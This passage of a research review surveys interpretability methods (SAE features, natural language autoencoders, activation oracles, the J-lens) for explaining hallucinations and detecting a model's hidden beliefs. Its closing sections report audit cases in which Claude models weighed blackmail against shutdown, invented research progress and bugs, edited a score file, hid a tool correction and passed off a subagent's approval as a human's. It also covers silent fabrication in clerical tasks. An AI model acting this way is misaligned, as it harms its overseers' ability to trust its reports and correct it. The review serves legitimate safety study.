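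*Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) suggests that some errors begin earlier. The model it studies wrongly answered "yes" to 453 of 1,500 questions about things that weren't in the image. Attention to the relevant part of the image was about 1.7 times as high for correct answers as for wrong ones in layers 10 to 20, and about 1.2 times as high in layers 21 to 31. If the problem were only in the later layers, the difference in layers 10 to 20 should have been small.

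The best evidence for an override comes from an intervention. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives models prompts that overstate a number, such as a request to describe four waterlilies when the image shows three. In each of three models, removing a small set of attention heads reduced these hallucinations by at least 40% and made the model more likely to correct the number, so the correct count must still have been available in many of these cases.

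A similar example is less clear. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, asked LLaVA-NeXT whether Bolivia covers part of the Amazon Basin according to a map that doesn't show Bolivia. It answered "yes". They then estimated how much each feature at each position contributed to "yes" over "no". In the image, the features that contributed most were active on the map's legend and country names. In the question, the word "Bolivia" contributed most. They conclude that the model read the map correctly and that the question misled it. But the features on the map also contributed to "yes", so they show only that the model used the relevant parts of the map, not that it read them correctly.

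Amplifying a feature with the input-based label "the word 'Barcelona' on street signs" made the model write that the map didn't show Bolivia "in its entirety" and that the map's extent was unclear. This answer was more cautious than before but still incorrect. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the feature because they expected it to make the model rely more on text in the image. Nothing in the label suggests such an effect. When they amplified 100 features labelled as objects and asked the model what it saw in a plain white image, only 11 changed the answer.

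### Steering away the fork

In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5 and inspected the 16 images that most activated each feature. A feature labelled "fork" was active on a photo of a table with cake, fruit, cookies and crackers but no fork, and LLaVA included a fork in its description. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model correctly answered that there was no fork. They found similar features for a missing tennis ball and for a dog in a photo of a partly hidden sheep.

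These cases look like false representations, and they combine an input-based label with an output-based test. But the test is weaker than it appears because, for the dog, the researchers set the feature to −10 instead of zero, which pushes the model away from dogs rather than only removing the false signal. They also show that strong suppression can stop the model from mentioning dogs and chairs that are really in a photo. A better test would set the fork feature to zero on this photo, and then on photos with real forks.

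In another case, LLaVA said that a black apple in a bowl of fruit was red. A feature labelled "red strawberries" was strongly active, and either suppressing it or amplifying two apple features changed the answer to "black". Lyu and colleagues treat the strawberry feature as a false signal. But if the bowl also contained strawberries, the feature was correct, and the model wrongly gave their colour to the apple.

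Their general method, contrastive neuron steering, doesn't need to know which object is missing. It adds noise to the image and compares the SAE features before (z) and after (z′):

steered features = z + λ(z − z′)

This amplifies whatever the noise weakened and suppresses whatever it strengthened. The method leaves out ten features that are among the most active on every image. With λ = 1, it gave these results on LLaVA-1.5:

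| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy, random absent objects | 84.6% | 87.8% |
| POPE accuracy, absent objects that often accompany those shown | 75.9% | 79.2% |
| CHAIR, captions with an absent object | 55.1% | 51.2% |
| AMBER, responses with a hallucination | 36.4% | 34.7% |

POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a photo. Its standard version has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects, so the rates of accepting absent objects and missing present ones can be calculated from the reported accuracy and F1 scores. When the absent objects were chosen at random, the share that the model wrongly accepted fell from about 18% to 13%. When they were objects that often appear alongside those in the photo, it fell only from 35% to 34%, and most of the improvement came from recognising more of the objects that were present. The method therefore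 helped least with objects like the fork, which the rest of the scene makes plausible.

The same calculation weakens another conclusion by Lyu and colleagues, that the features specific to each image are the main drivers of hallucinations. Setting those features to zero lowered POPE accuracy from 84.6% to 63.1%, while removing random features or the ten that are always active made almost no difference. But most of that drop came from the model missing real objects. The share it missed rose from 13% to 50%, while false acceptances rose only from about 18% to 24%.

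### Features that respond to noise

Features for recognisable concepts can be active even when the input contains nothing recognisable. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, gave a CLIP vision model 1.3 million images of random noise and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They then ran 50,000 ordinary photos through the model. For many features, the 16 photos with the strongest activation had closely related subjects. The researchers also added some of the features to the model's activations on 32 neutral photos. Some of these features changed the model's label to their concept on all 32 photos, which was the requirement for counting a feature as steerable.

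A second experiment used SAEs trained on ordinary data and made the input gradually more disordered. Cutting photos into small squares and shuffling them activated up to 38 more features on average than the original photos. Shuffling the individual words of a text activated up to 81 more in a small language model. Shuffling larger squares or longer runs of words, which preserves more of the original order, had a smaller effect.

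Descriptions drawn from activating examples can mislead when a feature is active on an input that lacks what the label names. Suppose a feature is active on photos of dogs and also on noise. The corpus contains no noise, so the explainer labels the feature "dogs", and the label passes an input test that compares dogs with other ordinary subjects. Someone who later sees the feature active on a badly blurred image will conclude that the model has detected a dog. It may be true that the model represents a dog there, in which case it has hallucinated one. But the feature may instead respond to a texture that dogs and noise share, in which case the label is too narrow.

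To test whether the feature leads the model to report a dog in noise, a researcher could remove the feature while the model processes the noise and check whether "dog" becomes less likely. More photos of dogs wouldn't settle this, and neither would the steering test. Adding a large amount of a feature to an ordinary photo may not have the same effect as the feature's normal activation on noise. Adding noisy, blank and shuffled inputs to the corpus would also help, because the explainer's input could then include them.

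Some of the results may be due to the SAEs. In the middle layers, two sets of SAEs trained on noise with different settings shared only 14% of their features. An SAE trained on ordinary photos may also need more features to reconstruct unfamiliar activations, even if the model doesn't represent more concepts. CLIP groups images by content, so a random direction in its activations might also select photos of similar things. Random directions would therefore be a useful comparison.

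### Features chosen by the model's errors

Another approach is to start from the hallucinations and look for features that are active when they occur. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* for Whisper, a speech recognition model that sometimes transcribes speech from recordings of background noise. Steering the features that best predicted these errors reduced the error rate from 72.6% to 14.1% in a small version of Whisper and from 86.9% to 27.3% in a large one. The researchers counted an error whenever Whisper's confidence scores didn't mark a recording as having no speech, so these rates don't depend on what the transcripts contained.

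Features chosen in this way can be useful even if they don't represent anything false. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robots that close their gripper on empty air and then carry on as if they were holding the object. They found features that were active around these events but not in successful attempts. Training the models to suppress those features and strengthen features linked to success reduced the hallucination rate by an average of 21.7 percentage points. But a feature that is active when a gripper closes on nothing could correctly represent an empty gripper. The training changed both groups of features together, so the improvement doesn't show whether the suppressed features represented an empty gripper or an object that wasn't there.

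### Fabricated facts in text models

Suresh and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors in text. They had Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 articles, and another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). The features active on the article at layer 11 explained about 27% of the variation in these scores. Setting the ten most predictive features to zero lowered the average score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. Almost any change might have improved some of these summaries because they were the worst, so setting ten random features to zero would be a useful control.

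Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, looked for features tied to particular false answers in Gemma-2 9B. For each feature, they calculated how much it favored the model's wrong answer over the correct one:

contribution = aᵢdᵢ · (u_wrong − u_correct)

Here aᵢdᵢ is the feature's output, and each u is a token's row in the output matrix. If aᵢ is 8, and the dot product of dᵢ is 0.3 with the wrong token's row and 0.1 with the correct token's row, the contribution is 8 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.6. The researchers kept the 100 features with the largest average contributions in layers 23 to 35 and trained a linear classifier on their activations.

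The classifier detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.93 on questions like those in its training data and 0.80 on a different set, TriviaQA. The best competing method reached 0.84 and 0.79, so the classifier's advantage nearly disappeared on TriviaQA. Random features from the same layers scored between 0.62 and 0.68 there, depending on the comparison.

The feature descriptions draw on both inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues selected features by their effect on the answer tokens, using a form of vocabulary projection. They then described four of them by looking at the questions that activated each one most, together with the model's wrong answers:

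- One feature accompanied the answer "1993" to questions about other years.
- Another accompanied numbers shifted by a fixed amount, such as four years too late.
- A third accompanied confusions between people in the same field, such as Tesla and Edison.
- The last accompanied confusions between other famous people, such as Tolkien and Rowling.

The paper calls these features causal, but the researchers did not remove or amplify them. Like any vocabulary projection, the calculation covers only direct effects. The descriptions are also based on association, since they report which errors occurred when the features were active.

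The "1993" feature may simply promote "1993", which would help when 1993 is the right answer. It looks like a hallucination feature partly because the researchers selected features whose strongest examples were almost all hallucinations. To test the label, they could ask the model questions whose correct answer is 1993 and see whether the feature is active. If it is, "promotes '1993'" is a better description than "replaces the correct year". Removing the feature on the original questions would show whether it causes the wrong answers.

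## Sentences generated from activations, and whether they go beyond the input

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activation in whole sentences, without first splitting it into features. Its descriptions are based on the activation itself rather than on a collection of activating examples or a measurement of the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026, and Anthropic uses it to audit Claude models before release. Much of what the descriptions contain is also in the model's input, which anyone can read without an NLA, even though the descriptions can sound like a report of what the model is thinking.

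### Turning an activation into text and back

An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) turns an activation h into a text t, and the activation reconstructor (AR) tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone:

t = AV(h)

ĥ = AR(t)

The verbalizer's fixed prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder token for that vector. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with a scaled copy of h, and the verbalizer generates four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which contains only the layers up to the one that h came from, processes these passages. A learned linear map with an offset then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into ĥ.

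As with an SAE, training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, but the code in between is English text:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(t)‖²

The average covers activations from a large corpus and the descriptions that the verbalizer samples for them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer affects the loss only through the words it samples, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely.

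The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This loss does not require the text to be readable, and without preliminary training the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages up to a cut-off point and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the summaries. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this style of writing.

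Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, so the NLA first learns to produce the kind of summary a reader of the input would write. At that stage its FVE is already 0.3 to 0.4, about half the final score.

Quoting the input could also produce a good score, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model's own layers and can process the quotation much as the model did. A description has fewer than 500 tokens, too few to quote a whole training text, but the last few words may be enough. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. For comparison, an NLA whose verbalizer received the activations at 12 neighbouring positions reached about 0.8. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared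 with 2.8 for a standard NLA. A high FVE is therefore weak evidence that a description goes beyond the input.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as which language the text is in. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes training the oracle on questions with known answers, without a reconstructor. Some questions are about hidden instructions to the model, some are yes-or-no classifications, and others are about which tokens come before or after the activation.

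With an oracle, a researcher can ask about a property directly instead of hoping that a description will mention it. But the question also gives the oracle a hint. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could produce a plausible answer from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their NLAs into oracles and found that simple rewording of the questions changed the scores by as much as 10%. One oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks. An NLA receives no question, but it can still make things up.

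### What the input settles and what the activation adds

The central test for either kind of description is whether it contains anything true that a reader of the input alone could not have written. Denamganaï's paper, from October 2026, defines this with three sets of statements about a forward pass, which is one run of the model on an input:

- **A_proc** contains every statement that is true of the forward pass.
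- **A_input** contains those that the input text settles on its own.
- **A_h** contains those that are true of every forward pass that would have produced the same activation h.

The activation adds whatever is in A_h but not in A_input. Invented claims have no separate set. Denamganaï treats them as confabulations, meaning fluent claims that fit the theme but aren't true of the activation.

Suppose researchers have trained a model to keep the word "snow" secret, and a user asks it for a hint. An NLA's description might contain three claims:

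| Claim | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The user wants a hint | The input settles it |
| The secret word is "snow" | The activation adds it, provided that h encodes the word |
| The user mentioned a holiday in Norway | The verbalizer invented it |

A claim can also be true without coming from the activation. If h doesn't encode the word and the verbalizer correctly guesses "snow" because that word is common in word games, the guess gives no information about h.

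For statements that the input settles, Denamganaï proves that a description can't improve on the input. Let Y be whether such a statement is true, T the input text, and I(Y; X) the amount of information that X carries about Y. Then

I(Y; t) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

Each step from text to activation to description can lose information about Y but can't add any. We can learn more from an activation than from the text only because the activation also depends on the model's weights. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could calculate every activation from the text. Others may learn something new from the activation, such as a secret word that training put into the weights.

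### Answers from the verbalizer's own knowledge

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call information privileged if people can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested Patchscopes and LIT, but not NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model's prompt without special training. LIT, a forerunner of activation oracles, trains a model to answer questions about activations.

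The first tests used benchmarks from earlier work. For example, a verbalizer might receive activations from a text about the United States and have to name the country's currency. Across six kinds of fact, LIT was right 64% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, and so was Llama itself when given only the text and the question. On a Ministral model, LIT scored 61%, while the model itself scored 68% when given only the text and the question. Patchscopes did worse on both models.

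The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations. When Llama answered from the reconstructed text, it again averaged 64%. LIT could therefore have reached its score by recovering the input and adding its own general knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues then taught the target model facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food. The verbalizer hadn't seen these facts. Averaged over six attributes, LIT's accuracy was:

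| What the target model had learned | LIT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the person's name | 33% |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 4% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% |

A verbalizer can often guess a country from a name, which explains much of the 33%. When the attributes were shuffled, the verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned.

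The researchers then trained a verbalizer on made-up facts, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. LIT now averaged 24% accuracy when the target model had also been trained on these facts, and 27% when it hadn't. Training the target model made no clear difference, so the correct answers probably came from the verbalizer. But a linear classifier trained on the target model's activations averaged only 25%, so these attributes may have been hard for any method to read.

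The same problem could affect an NLA. Its verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes and shares that model's knowledge, so a correct statement might come from either model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of their evaluations, so those evaluations can't show which.

### Secret words and latent knowledge

A better test uses a secret that neither the input nor the verbalizer contains. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 altered versions of each of four models, with each version trained to conceal a different word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered version's on the same input and gave the difference to an NLA trained for the original model. The NLA's descriptions named the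 secret word for most of the altered versions.

The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text consisted of standard formatting and "You are a helpful assistant." The word could not be inferred from this text, and the NLA had never been trained on the altered models, so the word must have come from the activations. This is the clearest evidence that NLA descriptions can go beyond the input. However, the case is a favourable one, because the researchers had the original model for comparison, and training a model around a single word may leave an unusually strong trace.

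Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model uses but can't report, which they call latent knowledge. They trained NLAs for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and chose three attributes that should help a model predict the next word:

- the age group of a blog's author, with three groups and 901 posts;
- the period of a piece of prose written between 1700 and 1920, with three periods and 996 excerpts;
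- the native language of someone writing an essay in English, with nine languages and 849 essays.

They removed documents that revealed the answer. They asked Qwen for each attribute in 32 wordings, once with the document and once with NLA descriptions of activations from that document. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. The verbalizer never saw the document, so the activations must have carried clues that Qwen failed to use when it answered directly.

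Whether these descriptions pass the central test depends on which model reads the text. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 identified the attributes much more accurately than Qwen. The clues were therefore in the input, and the NLA revealed something that Qwen couldn't report but a better reader could have inferred. For a model as capable as Opus 4.8, researchers would need attributes that are harder to infer.

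### The misleading hint

When a model gives a wrong answer, the text often doesn't show why. Bazzani and Mossing built a test of this from multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contains 31 questions. In the first 30, a black square marks the correct option, and in the last it marks a wrong one. Qwen answers the last question five times with the square and five times without it. The researchers keep two kinds of item:

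- **Influenced:** Qwen chooses the marked option with the square and the correct option without it.
- **Not influenced:** Qwen gives the same wrong answer either way.

They keep only items where Qwen gives the same answer in at least four of the five attempts. This leaves 438 items of each kind, matched for difficulty. Opus 4.8 reads an NLA description of the activation at the final square, along with 48 labelled descriptions from other items, and estimates the probability that the hint influenced Qwen.

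Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up to test whether descriptions report that the square marks right or wrong answers, which a reader can check against the text. Bazzani and Mossing ask what Qwen would have answered without the square, which the text doesn't contain. Scores on this test rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning and then stopped improving, and none of the researchers' changes to NLAs helped much.

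One possible explanation is that activations carry little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues on predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In that study, several activation-based methods, including NLAs, gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone.

Denamganaï's results suggest the opposite. He ran a hint test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, again using a run without the hint to check whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. A language model reading the descriptions recovered little of the effect once it could no longer rely on knowing the correct answers. So in these two models, the activations contained information about the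 hint's effect that the descriptions mostly left out. The same may be true of Qwen3-8B, and training a probe on Bazzani and Mossing's 876 items would test this directly.

### Silent fabrication

Bazzani and Mossing also wrote 62 clerical tasks that require the model to look up a fact, find a citation or check a status, which it can't do because a necessary tool is broken. They kept the cases where Qwen reliably made up the missing information and didn't admit it. They averaged the activations over a stretch of text around the made-up value, sampled 48 NLA descriptions of each average, and had Opus score from 0 to 10 how clearly each description indicated a fabrication.

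Some descriptions plainly indicated a fabrication, with phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts without a fabrication, only about 1% of descriptions scored 7 or more, the threshold for a detection. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

A careful reader could catch these fabrications from the transcript alone, since it has no source for the value. The descriptions might also show that Qwen represents the value as made up, which would distinguish a fabrication from an honest mistake. However, "mock" could instead mean that Qwen represented the whole task as artificial. The low false-positive rate counts against that reading if the honest transcripts came from equally artificial tasks.

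### How much the verbalizer makes up

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the input. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors at a "substantial rate", and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more often right than names or quotations, and even false claims usually had some connection to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

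The reconstructor also provides a weak check on whether claims are true. The researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to rely on.

Denamganaï measured how far a reader can use the descriptions to tell true statements from false ones. For 96 conversations with Qwen and 93 with Gemma, a language model wrote short true accounts of the conversation, then changed one or two claims in each to create up to eight false rivals. For example, a rival might replace "trademark" with "copyright". A second language model had to pick the true account using an NLA description of one activation near the end of the conversation. The score corrects for what the second model could guess without the right evidence:

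gain = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Accuracy is the share of rival accounts that the true account beats, with ties counting as half. The baseline is the same figure when the description comes from a different conversation. With a baseline of 0.56 and an accuracy of 0.615, the gain is 0.055 out of a possible 0.44, or about 12%.

| Evidence | Gain |
|---|---|
| NLA description, Qwen | 12% |
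| NLA description, Gemma | About 25% |
| Activation oracle, Gemma | 19% |
| Logit lens, either model | At most 7% |
| Transcript | 92–100% |

The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. For Qwen, the methods that read the descriptions or the activation gained 58% to 74% on that task. The comparison with the transcript is demanding, because one activation may not contain every detail of a conversation. The oracle also received only a general request to describe the text, and it read a layer it was not trained on. Even so, the results fit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that NLAs are better on themes than on details.

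### Changes to training

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for accuracy. Opus compared each description with the text and with four continuations that Qwen might write, and scored it from 1 to 9. Using the reward for fifty rounds at the end of training made the claims about the text substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague. An NLA trained with it throughout wrote of an "academic event or presentation announcement" where another had named universities and a Korean club, not always correctly.

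Claims about the model's inner state didn't affect this reward, because Opus couldn't check them. The change therefore improves the part of a description that a reader could already compare with the input. It may not make the other claims more reliable.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, go further in the same direction with AVPO. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and another answers questions using only the reconstruction. Training favors reconstructions that preserve the gist, the details, and names and numbers. On texts of up to 64 tokens, AVPO beat the best earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about the gist and 9.3 on questions about details. The outputs also became more repetitive, and in the version with the largest gain on gist, 37% consisted largely of repeated phrases. AVPO aims to recover the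 input, so a perfect result would contain nothing new to someone who had read the input.

Bazzani and Mossing's other changes give the verbalizer more to work with:

- **Several layers:** the verbalizer receives activations from layers 8 to 35 instead of layer 24 alone. Some secret words were easier to find in earlier layers.
- **Earlier positions:** a learned weighting combines the activations from the preceding text into one extra vector.
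- **Averages over longer passages:** some training examples use the mean activation of 4 to 256 tokens, so that one description can cover a whole passage. An NLA normally writes hundreds of tokens about every activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a long transcript.

Averaging helps with some kinds of information and hurts with others. The secret word appeared mostly in descriptions of the start of the model's turn, so averaging over a longer passage diluted it. Signs of fabrication were spread over the whole made-up passage, so averaging made them clearer until the average included the surrounding text. An NLA with the first two changes and the accuracy reward, but not the averaging, beat the standard version on most of the tests.

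More training didn't always help. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds, but over the next 400 they went in different directions:

| Test | After round 100 | Bazzani and Mossing's possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading hint, age of blog author | Little change | The activations contain little more of this information |
| Period of a text, method used in a maths problem | Decline | The information does little to help reconstruction |
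| Secret words, concepts added by steering | Improvement for most of training | The NLA is still learning to report what it can read |

Those scores fell while the FVE kept rising, so reconstruction can improve without the descriptions becoming more useful. In the maths test, Qwen has to answer immediately, and a judge decides whether the description names a plausible method, such as "using Vieta's formula". Someone who saw only the problem might name the same method, so a high score would not show that the description goes beyond the input.

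### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description is enough to identify an activation, when it should test whether the description explains it. For example, a description might include two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, so the second, which is the actual explanation, could be missing or false without lowering the score.

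Denamganaï proves a related result. If an NLA swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in every description and its reconstructor swapped them back, its FVE would be exactly the same, but the descriptions would mislead everyone who read them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code, since the FVE fell only slightly when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. Denamganaï found some private conventions in Gemma's NLA but not in Qwen's, and they didn't account for the poor results on false rivals. He also cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner deliberately started an NLA with implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims counted as plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard NLA's.

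The best reply is that an NLA also offers a way to test its explanations by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit a description, pass both versions through the reconstructor, and use the difference to steer the model:

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". Changing the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, though this worked only about half the time.

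That edit might have just promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't mention a particular number. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. We would expect this effect if the description had correctly identified how the model was using the reward.

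Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but don't think it must be a belief about the reward. The steering vector might act like a new instruction in the prompt, for example. Small changes to the prompt also altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service. A useful control would be to edit a claim known to be false and see whether that steers the model just as well.

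The reply therefore shows an easy way to get a better test of explanations than the FVE, though it doesn't justify using the FVE itself as one. Šekrst and Geld propose much the same procedure. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also want NLA reports to list claims that identify a state separately from claims about what it does, and to give the error rate on claims that people can check.

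In May 2026, Anthropic advised reading the descriptions for their themes instead of relying on single claims, and looking for independent evidence before fully trusting a finding. Šekrst and Geld object that such evidence is hardest to get for the most important findings, such as whether a model believes it is being tested or whether it has a hidden goal, because nobody can observe these directly.

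## Exposing a model that lies or acts on an unstated belief

If a model writes that a loss-making company made a profit, it may have misread the accounts or it may be lying, and only an explanation that reveals its belief can tell the two apart. Suppose the model has one feature for the belief that the company made a loss, another for the belief that it made a profit, and another for the belief that the task is a test. The four combinations of evidence, belief and output would then look like this:

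| Case | Active feature | The input shows | The model writes | The feature promotes in most other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and honest | Belief in a loss | A loss | "Loss" | "Loss" |
| Mistaken | Belief in a profit | A loss | "Profit" | "Profit" |
| Lying | Belief in a loss | A loss | "Profit" | "Loss" |
| Acting on an unstated belief | Belief that this is a test | A loss, and no mention of a test | "Loss", plus a warning | "Test", "fake" |

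If we labeled features by the input alone, we would mislabel the mistaken model's feature and find no useful label for a model's belief that it is being tested. If we used only the reply, we would mislabel the lying model's feature. The label in the last column matches the model's belief in every case, but only if the model usually says what it believes.

### Beliefs that the input doesn't show

An explainer working from ordinary examples would choose "accounts that show a profit" as the label for the feature that represents the model's belief in a profit. This label is usually right, but it is wrong for accounts the model misreads as showing a profit. Collecting only the misread accounts doesn't help much. One might list last year's figures first, another might print losses in brackets, and a third might open with a paragraph about record sales. They have little in common except the conclusion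 the model drew from them. Without access to that conclusion, an explainer would probably choose a label like "financial documents".

A belief that the task is a test is even harder to describe from inputs because the cues vary. One input might contain a secret that turns up at a suspiciously convenient moment, and another a customer called John Doe. Outputs are more useful here because a researcher can amplify the feature while the model is discussing something else and see whether the model starts to call things fake.

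### Why a lie needs other contexts

Labelling a feature by what the model said while the feature was active fails when the model lies. Suppose a model believes a company made a loss but writes "profit" to reassure investors. The feature for the loss is active as the model writes, so this method would label it "profit", repeating the lie. Measuring the feature's effect can also fail if the researcher measures it only on the prompt that led to the lie, because a clearer representation of the loss may make the model more likely to write "profit" there.

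Averaging over other contexts can solve this problem. As a constructed example, suppose that one unit of the feature raises the logit of "loss" relative to "profit" by 2 when the model is honest, and lowers it by 3 when the model is lying. If the model lies in a share q of the contexts, the average effect is

2(1 − q) − 3q = 2 − 5q

If 1% of the contexts are lies, the average effect is 1.95, so the feature's label is "loss" even when the model says the opposite. The average changes sign only if the model lies in more than 40% of the contexts. This is why the Jacobian lens, which averages effects over a thousand unrelated texts, might show a belief that the model is hiding.

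An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that effects can reverse in this way. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 texts that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and a visit to the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the country described or a country that the text did *not* describe. Then they removed the J-lens vector for "France" from a band of earlier layers. The model could still name France when asked to, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often. Removing the vector for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. So the model's representation of France helped keep "France" out of the answer when the model had to avoid it, although the same vector promotes "France" on average. Hiding a fact may well work similarly, though avoiding a word on request isn't lying.

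### Beliefs the model never voices

The argument depends on the model saying what it believes in some contexts. Suppose a model never mentions tests in its conversations, whatever it believes about them. The feature for that belief would then have no effect on whether the model says "test". Steering with the feature might make the model add more warnings, and the output-anchored label would be "promotes caution", which describes the behavior but not the belief.

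The J-lens could still work, because it averages over text like that used in pretraining, not over the model's conversations. People in ordinary text often say that something is fake or a test, and the model has to predict those words. The belief would be readable if the model uses the same direction for a test it doesn't mention as for one that a character in a novel talks about, but that isn't guaranteed.

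Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can use a property without its name appearing in the J-lens readout. When the model only had to predict the next word of a passage in British spelling, it continued with "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions. The name appeared at several positions when the task was to name the dialect. In another test, sentences in the past tense raised the output of a linear probe for tense by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. The researchers warn that a misaligned behavior could become similarly automatic with enough practice. A J-lens readout without suspicious words is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't hiding anything, and training a model against the readout could weaken that evidence further.

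### What the J-lens audits found

Gurnee and colleagues published their audits of several Claude models in July 2026. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The emails reveal an executive's affair, as well as the same person's plan to shut the assistant down later that day. Before the model had written anything, "leverage" and "scandal" appeared in the J-lens on the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" on the shutdown announcement. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the prompt. Other cases came from audits of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6:

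| What the model did | Words in the J-lens |
|---|---|
| Ignored forged search results and reported invented research progress | "Fake", "injection" and "fraud" on the search results |
| Invented a software bug after failing to find a real one | "Panic" at the change of plan, "fake" on the word "add" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "Manipulation" on the false figures, "realistic" in the sentence where it decides to edit |
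| Silently replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one | "Hiding" before the answer arrived, "secret" just after |
| Presented a subagent's approval as a human's | "Fake" and "fraud" in the message, "unsafe" during the action |

These words fit the events, but they don't show who is deceiving whom. In the blackmail case, "fake" seems to mean that the scenario is artificial; in the search results case, that somebody else forged the text; and in the bug case, that the model itself is making something up. The J-lens lists concepts without the relations between them, so a reader has to infer those from the transcript. "Hiding" is an even weaker sign of deception, because it appeared before the tool had returned the wrong answer. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt, which describes tool calls as private.

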